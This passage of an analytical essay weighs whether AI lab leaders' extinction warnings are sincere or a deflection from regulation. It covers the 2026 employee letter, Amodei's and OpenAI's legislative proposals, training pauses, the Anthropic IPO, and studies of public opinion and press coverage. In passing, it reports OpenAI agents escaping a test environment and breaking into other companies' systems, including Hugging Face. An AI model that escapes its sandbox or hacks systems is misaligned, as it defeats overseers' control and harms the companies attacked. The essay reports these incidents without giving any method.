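About a year before his article, Lovely asked an employee of a leading laboratory whether its founders took extinction seriously. The employee had discussed this privately "with basically everyone relevant" and thought it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The employee spoke anonymously, which carries little risk. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a greater risk by complaining publicly that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

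More than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Most of them gave up little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, accused the letter's writers of "softpedaling". He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately.

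Early figures in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show how much support varied between companies.

| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Anthropic's employees signed at about five times the rate of Google's, perhaps because worried people choose to work at Anthropic, or because it is easier to sign a letter when your chief executive has signed it too. The 90 per cent who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter.

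Some signatories went well beyond the shared text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A ban would destroy much of his employer's value, so saying this in public is riskier for an employee than signing the shared text.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, gave up more. He resigned in September 2026, two months before he was due to receive his first Anthropic shares (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, taken the shares and posted the same message. He criticised both companies, even though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure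 the companies were under, but did not call it fake.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He knew his colleagues better than an outside critic could, though he had been at Anthropic only four months. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead. This fits motivated reasoning, since Anthropic's staff could honestly fear AI and still be too quick to believe that a rival's victory would be worse.

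Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

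The percentage is a personal judgment that nobody can check. His remark about Anthropic is more useful, because a regulator could quote it to argue for stricter rules, and a nervous customer could quote it when cancelling a contract. A company using fear as advertising would prefer its head of alignment science to say that AI is dangerous and that the company knows how to make it safe.

### How the executives changed their emphasis

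The executives' public statements have changed more than we would expect if their beliefs had stayed the same. Lovely collected several of the quotations in this table.

| Executive | Earlier statement | Later statement | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, on extinction | February 2015: AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | November 2023: "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct" | ChatGPT had made OpenAI a major business |
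| Altman, on speed | May 2025: required government approval would be "disastrous" | July 2026: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" | OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| Amodei | March 2025: "I am actually not that pessimistic" | July 2026: signs a letter on "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" | Claude was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code |
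| Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | April 2024: work planned for the next year is not "in the ballpark of those types of risks" | Meta was building much more capable models |

Altman's reassurance in November 2023 came only six months after he signed the statement on extinction. He went further in September 2024 with an optimistic essay, "The Intelligence Age", which did not mention extinction and discussed only one specific harm, disruption to jobs. That month, Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

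Altman stopped giving warnings when a new one would have helped supporters of SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophe. That timing would be strange if he believed that warnings protected OpenAI from regulation. Lovely suspects that the founders softened their language as their companies grew mainly because they feared regulation. On that view, they meant their early warnings and later kept quiet for strategic reasons, which is nearly the reverse of the usual accusation. Lovely allows that they may instead have changed their minds after seeing how AI developed.

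Altman's tone changed again after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A sincere person would probably warn more strongly after such an event. But the Trump administration had begun acting as a gatekeeper for new models that spring, so Altman also had a practical reason to sound cooperative.

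Amodei's views changed less than his quotations in the table suggest. In October 2024 he published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Five months later he told an interviewer that he was not that pessimistic, but immediately added that if people handled AI wrongly there was "maybe not that much room for error".

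## Do the 2026 requests for binding limits answer the charge?

The requests answer part of the charge. In June and November 2026 Amodei asked for laws that would let the government stop Anthropic's own models. It would be strange for someone trying to avoid regulation to ask for this, unless he was sure that Congress would refuse. OpenAI's request of 30 November is vaguer and would not bind anyone as it stands. Both companies have also slowed some of their work, but only by weeks. Their requests contain little about discrimination, deepfakes or children's safety.

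### A power to block models

In June Anthropic released a legislative proposal along with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Officials could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

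Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to drop its attorney general's power to penalise poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic now wanted to give the federal government a much stronger version of that power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

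Amodei explained why Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help someone kill millions of people, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He feared that a law written too early would make companies do pointless work and miss the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When it fixed a list of requirements in advance, he wrote, items that mattered very little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He therefore wanted developers to disclose their tests and incidents first, so that legislators could write a better law later.

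Amodei changed his position because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking showed that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic had given much the same reason for caution about regulation when it negotiated over SB 1047 in 2024, so Amodei did not invent that reason afterwards. But the reason was convenient, since it led a young company to support the available laws that would cost it least, and motivated reasoning could have produced it as easily as careful thought.

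### Slowing down

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported OpenAI's call for a slowdown on 9 September. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because he feared that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

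Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is one obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
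- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. No law enforced its promise.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, saying the idea "made little sense back then". He thought researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how alignment goes right and wrong, and thought an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

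This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out legislatures. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate about how society should use AI. A pause in 2023 would also have given the public that time, and Congress could have used it to work on legislation.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation and described the steps Anthropic was already taking towards them. Parekh (2026), in the AI industry newsletter *AI*, points out that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that Amodei calls those steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

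| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block release, training or internal use | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
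| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's at every frontier developer | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones, which an agency could extend | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security | Has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks |

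The November plan is stricter than the June one because it would let the government intervene while a model was still inside the company. This matters because a model can escape, or speed up AI research, before anyone sells it. It would also be expensive for Anthropic if officials stopped a training run it had already half paid for.

Amodei rejected two protections that a company trying to avoid regulation would want. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. OpenAI had supported such a shield in Illinois seven months earlier. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agreed with Amodei on both points,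 though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

### How much time the speed limit would buy

The waiting period would probably delay the most advanced AI by months rather than years, because the company could keep using its previous, only slightly worse model for research while a new one waited. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37.

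In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) presents the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. These estimates come from the same family of models as Gould and Bostock's, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation.

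If the estimates are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for a year or two. The rest would have to come from his other principles or from a longer wait. Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous models, but would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on disputed judgements about whether a model is safe. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

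### What the other laboratories asked for

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

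They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

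A perplexity score is easier to check than a company's assurance that its model is safe. But the score depends on the text, because a children's story is easier to predict than a contract. Laboratories would need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training. They would also need to work out which scores indicate real dangers, since perplexity does not directly measure whether a model can help make a virus or whether people can still monitor the model.

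OpenAI did give up some secrecy to support the idea. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had published the company's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Without those details, their plan amounts to a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law contained binding duties, so the company did not oppose them all, but its November request is much easier to satisfy than Amodei's.

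VandeHei and Allen describe two other statements from the same week. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Regulation would be binding, though a pact might not be, and neither man said which duties his company would accept. At the time, Google was opposing the Massachusetts provision on independent evaluation.

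| Request | Legal force | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Binding tests and a power to block models | Tests for cyberattacks, with separate proposals on jobs, surveillance and weapons. Nothing on discrimination, deepfakes or children's safety |
| Amodei, September | Voluntary for Anthropic, with a request that governments require evaluators elsewhere | No separate measures in the three steps |
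| Amodei, November | Binding on frontier developers | No separate measures in the five principles, but ordinary liability would remain |
| Altman and Brockman, November | An agreement among laboratories, with no enforcement | Limits on capability would not address them |
| Hassabis, November | A global pact, without details | None specified |
| Suleyman, November | Regulation, without details | None specified |

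### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where the company was training it. Altman and Brockman said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Eleven days is a noticeable loss for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. But continuing after the escape could have led to lawsuits, resignations or government action, so a company with no fear of extinction might have paused too. The pause is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

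Anthropic's training delay is better evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

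He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. The benefit to the rest of the world looks smaller. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, and it also leaves out the benefit Anthropic was seeking, a model that is harder to steal and better aligned.

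According to Parekh, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from developing capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than a hundred others, including several of its most senior capability leads. A hundred people is about 2 per cent of its estimated workforce, but the most experienced researchers are the hardest to replace. The pause in general releases may cost the company more, because it forgoes public sales of any model it holds back.

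Investors did not seem to mind, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, so 8 per cent is $140 billion. If the delay caused the rise, even a purely strategic executive would have been glad to announce it. But Anthropic also disclosed a major result in cryptography that day, and we cannot tell from one morning's trading which news buyers were responding to.

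### Sales, spending and the stock market

The companies kept releasing models and building infrastructure. OpenAI released its Astra models around the time of its September appeal, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Fortune reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments has to grow quickly and cannot afford to hold back its best products for long.

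On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Huamani wrote that shareholders would now press the company to profit from a technology that its own leaders describe as an existential threat. Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He said Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and use the difference to build its models properly.

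Häggström had earlier likened Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous models, so the waits would total 84 days. Häggström doesn't doubt that AI could kill everyone, and he thinks anyone who believes this should stop development rather than slow it.

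Critics have also suggested that the warnings were meant to help sell shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, identified the stock market listings investors expected and the midterm elections as possible motives. Both companies needed to raise money, and a reputation for caution could set them apart from others doing the same when investors were nervous.

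The timing gives this explanation some support, since Amodei published his September essay about two months before the listing. But the explanation does not account for his November essay, in which he made stricter demands eleven days after the company had collected the money. He could still have wanted to support the share price, which had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. However, a government power to halt Anthropic's training runs would be a risk for shareholders.

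Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave to prospective investors, put "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at the top of its list of dangers. Companies normally list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over a concealed one. The admission is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

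### Do the proposals suit Anthropic?

Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei is sincere. But he complained that every proposal in the September essay benefited Anthropic, and that the company could later revise any proposal that got in its way. Karpf wrote that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

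Amodei would reply by pointing to what he calls the race to the top. In his November essay he argued that a successful company can spread good safety practices, because its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If he is right, raising money serves the mission, because a leading company has more influence. He admits that leading also speeds up the industry. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that by Amodei's own account a company in second place could still set an example.

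The race to the top is an unusually convenient theory for a chief executive because it makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Amodei may still be right, but he has good reason to be less confident in the theory than in his fear of AI.

Some of the proposals suit Anthropic. It already runs many of the tests it wants the law to require, and stricter limits on chip exports to China would hold back Chinese competitors. The waiting period is harder to fit into Karpf's account. It would apply only near the frontier, so a laboratory a year behind could continue at full speed while Anthropic waited. The company with the best model would also lose the most from being unable to use it for research. The power to block models would likewise affect the leading companies first. These burdens differ from the fixed costs that Sacks says big laboratories can absorb.

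Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is more convincing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He thought that without that power, the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen depended on Enron for fees and approved its accounts, which hid large debts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

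Pay could produce the same result without corruption. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with similar skills who earned $80,000 would sit beside much richer Anthropic staff and would probably apply to join them. If Anthropic's funders matched the staff's pay, the evaluator would depend on people with a stake in the company.

This criticism applies fully to the arrangement that Anthropic adopted in September, which the company can end at any time. It applies less to the laws Amodei wants, since the June proposal would exclude evaluators with financial ties to a developer and let the government act on the remaining evaluators' findings. The November plan would also require every frontier developer to give evaluators internal access, but Congress would still have to decide who pays them and whether they may later work for the companies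 they have inspected.

### Military use and the harms left out

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk and giving less priority to present dangers. Her main example was military technology, where AI systems are "already used to kill people". She thinks companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than warfare, mass surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres.

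Her point about hacking is the weakest. Amodei put a real hacking incident at the centre of his September essay, and the June proposal would require tests for cyberattacks. He also addressed surveillance and weapons. In June he proposed to stop the police and other agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for analysis. He wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and to make all such weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers. He wrote that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices their data centres cause, and he proposed wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

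But he accepts most of what Shoker objects to. He thinks democracies may legitimately need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and he wants allied countries to build AI-powered drones together. His five principles for frontier legislation in November include none of the June proposals on surveillance, weapons or jobs. Legislators who adopted only those principles would do little to regulate military use.

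In replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. Neither reply addressed Shoker's argument about war.

A company can reasonably ask for one law at a time, just as a bill on aircraft safety need not deal with airline pricing. The omission would be better evidence of deflection if Amodei or Altman had used the November plans to argue against rules on present harms. Amodei did nearly the opposite. He asked Congress to leave states free to regulate in most areas and to preserve ordinary liability, which injured people can use whatever kind of harm they suffered.

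### The letter on cyber defence

In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and dozens of other companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. They named hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure among the likely targets. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI through trusted security providers.

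Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded the same day. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy. Branch said the industry had fought meaningful regulation and was now crying for help with dangers it had helped create. He argued that if a threat was serious enough to need urgent public action, it also needed binding rules, independent oversight and accountability for the companies responsible. He expected the plan in the letter to enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from the way companies develop AI.

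This criticism of the letter is hard to answer. The letter's main requests put the work on governments, and some of the money the signatories asked them to spend would probably go to companies that sell AI or cloud computing. This is closer to selling a remedy for a problem that the seller helped to cause. It is not deflection, since criminals were already using AI to break into computers.

Branch's charge is less fair as a criticism of each company. By August Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing and a power to block its models, and OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audit law. The charge fits Microsoft and Amazon better, because lobbyists for both had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Hospitals would still need better defences even if Congress passed every rule Public Citizen wants, because attackers can use models that people have already downloaded.

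### What it costs to ask

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for everyone, and attributed the gap to the pressure to balance safety with investors' demands. A sincere executive could have good reason to accept a shorter wait voluntarily than he wants the law to impose, even though doing so looks hypocritical.

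Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories compete. If one slows down alone, it loses $10 billion of business to the other. If a law slows both, each loses $1 billion. A sincere executive values the reduction in danger at $1 billion if only his laboratory slows, and at $3 billion if both do. Slowing alone would leave him $9 billion worse off, while the law would leave him $2 billion better off. He would therefore keep racing and ask Congress to slow both laboratories, which is what Amodei and Altman say they are doing.

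A purely strategic executive would lose $1 billion under the same law and gain nothing from the reduced danger. He might still ask for it if the request earned his company $100 million in goodwill, whether or not Congress acted. Asking would then be profitable as long as it raised the chance of the law by less than ten percentage points. In June, Axios found nothing so strict under serious consideration in Washington, so a request of this kind had a low expected cost at the time.

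Asking for binding limits becomes riskier for a large company as Congress comes closer to passing a law, because the company's support could then decide the outcome. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company acting strategically would probably go quiet then, or find faults in the bill, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. OpenAI can already show that it wants outsiders to have real access to its models by dropping its opposition to the Massachusetts provision.

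## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Talk of catastrophe probably doesn't draw the public's attention away from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it without consistently making them less worried about present harms. The evidence on journalists and lawmakers is thinner. News organisations cover present harms far more than existential risk, and legislators have kept working on present harms, but nobody has measured how much attention these harms would have received without the executives' warnings.

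This evidence bears only indirectly on why an executive gave the warning, because he could have tried to distract people and failed. Still, if the warnings plainly did not distract people, it would be odd to keep using them for that purpose for three years.

### What extinction headlines do to public opinion

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

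Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the topic would differ between groups but the writing style would not.

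Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

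| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
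| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *p*-value is roughly how often a change that large would occur by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if all 69 were wrong.

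The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms, which is the opposite of distraction, though the third experiment did not clearly confirm this. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise instead, but it recruited only Americans, so it cannot rule out an effect on the British participants.

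Participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as more likely. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. Someone trying to replace fear of present harms with fear of existential ones would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is not much like following the news for three years, and people may act differently from how they answer a survey. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could rate both extinction and deepfakes ten out of ten. Calo's argument was about such choices, because money and attention are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, to say whether they supported AI policies and to consider signing a petition for responsible AI development. But their article gives results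 only for the three ratings, so it doesn't show whether people who have read about extinction demand less from their government on deepfakes or discrimination.

The choice of control group also limits what the experiments can show. With a control group that read nothing, researchers can test whether extinction stories reduce existing worries, but not what happens when newspapers print those stories in place of ones about deepfakes. To test that, they would need to compare people who read one kind of story with people who read the other.

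### Which warnings make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and so saw each message about three times on average. For each question, they chose the strongest and the weakest reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

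Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Executives also warn that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so the public does not ignore every catastrophe they warn of.

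This kind of test only ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message can change the average a lot. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. A better-written message about extinction might have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, since they take the risk of extinction seriously and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophe. This reverses the deflection charge, because campaigners would use concern about present harms to get rules on future ones. The strategy assumes that attention to one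 danger spreads to the other, but they admit that it might not, because legislators could stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

Search data fit their ranking. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were rare even then. News about suicides linked to chatbots produced far more searches in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" did not rise noticeably above zero until then. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are a rough guide to public concern, because a single news story can cause a brief spike.

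Warning of extinction would be a poor way for a company to get voters to demand a licence for frontier models, and probably a poor way to make them forget the risks chatbots pose to children. But the warnings could still help a company if they filled the news and moved nobody to act, because legislators would face less pressure than if the same space had gone to jobs and children. Whether that happened depends on what the press covered.

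### What the press covers

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described at least one negative effect of AI. An article could fall into more than one category.

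| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Some of the articles on societal risks were about possible future harms, such as job losses from AI, so the first row overstates coverage of present harms. Discrimination and privacy are a fairer comparison. Each appeared in about 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

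Regional differences in coverage give mixed evidence on whether existential risk crowds out other harms. European outlets gave existential risk an unusually large share of coverage, 9 per cent, but were also above the global average on societal risks, rights, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Middle Eastern outlets gave existential risk the same share and covered societal risks the least, while African outlets covered existential risk the least and societal risks the most. Regions differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

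These figures are also rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls. The AI model they used to sort the harms put about 15 per cent of a test sample in a plainly wrong category. More importantly, they combined nearly three years of news into one total, so we can't tell whether coverage of discrimination fell after the executives' statement in May 2023.

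Two other analyses do look at change over time, but both compare the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the statement. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. A critic could reasonably object to this vagueness, since a reader who hears only that AI is dangerous learns nothing about biased hiring software. But journalists may have become vaguer because many more of them were suddenly writing about AI, regardless of what AI companies said.

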